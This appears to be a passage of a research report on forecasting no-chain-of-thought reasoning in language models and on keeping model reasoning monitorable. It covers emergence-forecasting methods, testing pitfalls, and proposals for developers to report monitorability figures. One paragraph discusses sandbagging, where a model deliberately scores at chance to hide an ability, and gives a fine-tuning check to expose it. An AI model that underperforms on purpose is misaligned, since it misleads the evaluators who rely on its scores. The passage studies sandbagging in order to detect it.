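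Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. Its predicted range contained the right step in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The test needed runs with different seeds because five public Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, and a forecast that always gave that number would have seemed perfect.

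The experiment also included runs that could not learn to copy, either because the data contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms on these. But when Howe designed a language in which reading the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs that couldn't learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying in the model's predictions.

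For latent reasoning, the early sign could be that patching the intermediate fact begins to change the answer. For comparison, researchers could train models on every fact but no two-hop text, or train models with too few layers for two lookups.

Howe's method needs a mechanism that researchers already understand, and it has worked only in small networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale results and internal variables as an open problem.

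A registered forecast of no-CoT scores should also beat two simple alternatives, repeating the last known value and continuing the earlier trend. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 tried to predict how individual runs would continue, and neither did better overall than repeating the last known value. When progress was flat, they predicted gains that did not occur.

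OpenAI links no-CoT reasoning to perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, so perplexity could be used to forecast no-CoT reasoning scores. A developer could measure it as soon as pretraining ends and register a forecast before the later stages of training. If a looped model scored far above its forecast while ordinary models stayed close to theirs, that would favour the explanation that the looped design itself caused the jump. If both stayed close, looping would matter only by improving text prediction.

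### Early warning from fine-tuned models

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, the trend in their scores is little help in predicting the scale at which models will succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make this prediction. Fine-tuning a model on the task lets it rise above chance at a smaller scale than few-shot prompting does, and more fine-tuning data lowers that scale further. Researchers can therefore measure this scale with different amounts of data and extrapolate to the scale needed without fine-tuning.

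Suppose models need a pretraining loss of 2.0 to beat chance after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, and 1.9 after fine-tuning on 400. If each tenfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by another 0.1, a model with only four examples in its prompt will need a loss of about 1.7. Snell and colleagues used a more flexible curve:

- Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the threshold, B is the starting score and A sets how fast scores rise after the threshold.
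- E = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted to the results.

They fitted the curve using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, with 3 billion parameters. They then checked the predictions against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. To see how early they could have made each forecast, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and tried again:

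| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, these figures amount to five to eleven months of warning. The GSM8K figure is less reliable than it looks, because one forecast made with more advanced checkpoints narrowly failed. In another test, the method correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, would pass the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first.

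Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large. It later released a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model but trained it on different data, so its results can't confirm or refute the forecast.

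To apply the method to latent reasoning, researchers would fine-tune small models on different numbers of two-hop questions, forbid written steps, and test the models on new combinations of facts. The forecast could be wrong because fine-tuning might teach shortcuts, create an ability that ordinary pretraining would never produce, or fail to reveal one that pretraining would produce. The last problem is possible because Karmim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on two-hop questions didn't help with facts absent from two-hop pretraining text.

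The method also assumes that scores rise gradually after the threshold, so it predicts when improvement will begin but not whether it will be sudden. Snell and colleagues note that the relationship between loss and ability may not carry over to a different architecture, so a forecast based on ordinary models could fail for a looped one. If the method still worked for ordinary models trained on the same data, that failure would be evidence that the change in design was responsible.

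### What could produce a false result

Contamination is the most familiar problem. A model's score may jump because its new training set includes the test questions. Testers should generate new questions after training ends and compare scores on old and new ones of the same type. Training on similar tasks is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can make progress look more predictable than it is and distort comparisons between older and newer models. Giving every model the same fine-tuning on the task before the test would reduce the differences in prior training.

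Models can take shortcuts even in artificial tasks. Howe's first design let a model copy by position instead of finding the earlier match. Howe found the problem in a small trial before the main experiment and fixed it by varying the distance between repeats. For two-hop questions, testers should measure how well a model does with the first fact removed from the question, and use patching to check that changing the intermediate fact changes the answer.

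A commercial service may also do hidden reasoning before returning an answer that seems immediate. Testers can force the answer to come first where the service allows it, check the reported reasoning tokens, and see whether harder questions take longer. They can also ask problems that no single forward pass could plausibly solve, such as squaring a number a thousand times, each time taking the remainder after division by a large number. Correct answers would suggest the service had used hidden steps or a tool.

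Weak prompting can hide an ability until someone finds a better prompt. When METR compared two sets of testing software on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the older set. In a study of latent reasoning, every model should get the same set of prompts, with and without filler and repeats. Reporting the best result from 20 prompts exaggerates a model's ability, so testers should use one set of questions to choose the prompt and report its score on another.

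A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If the next version stopped doing so, the score would jump without any change in ability. On a four-option test with 300 questions, guessing gives an average of 25% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a score below 20% would be suspicious, but a more careful model could aim for 25%. To check for this, testers can fine-tune the model on a few hundred correct answers and give an earlier checkpoint the same training. If only the later model improves sharply, it probably had the ability before fine-tuning, though poor prompting may have hidden it instead of sandbagging.

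### Who can run the tests

Outsiders with enough computing power can do all the experiments on open models. They can also test each new commercial model on fresh questions soon after its release, which would at least establish a reliable trend over time. If a service doesn't report probabilities, they can estimate them by asking the same question many times. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a similar measure called PassUntil, which can detect very small improvements, but its developers tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

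Government evaluators can start before a model is released. Taylor and colleagues report that AISI uses its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models easy or hard to monitor. But only developers can compare a commercial model's checkpoints, relate its scores to its true size and training compute, or train a version of it without loops.

Several proposals would make some of this information public. The most detailed is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Independent evaluators would verify the figures without needing to see the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Among open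 models that reason in text, Redwood has found none with a depth above 17,000, so a much higher figure would stand out.

Companies could also, or instead, report how much a change in architecture or training improves no-CoT scores compared with overall capability. Redwood suggests comparing the result with the historical relationship between the two. This would directly test the design explanation. Redwood also wants the no-CoT scores to come from models fine-tuned substantially on similar tasks, which would reduce the problems of weak prompting and sandbagging.

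Including scores from internal prototypes would be especially useful. If a company releases one model that scores 10% and then another that scores 60%, outsiders see a jump. Scores of 20%, 35% and 50% from unreleased models in between would show that progress had been gradual. Redwood's proposal doesn't include scores from checkpoints within a training run, so it could still miss a sudden change during one.

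draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, calls on all frontier developers to publish how their models' no-CoT ability relates to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If several companies did this with the same test, researchers could check whether one curve fits them all and which models lie above it.

Current reporting commitments mostly concern how well people can monitor models, not how latent reasoning develops. Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced in March 2026 that OpenAI's system cards would report controllability alongside monitorability, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, including five random samples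 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can show how a company ran a test, but five are too few to confirm the score, since a model that is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all five right.
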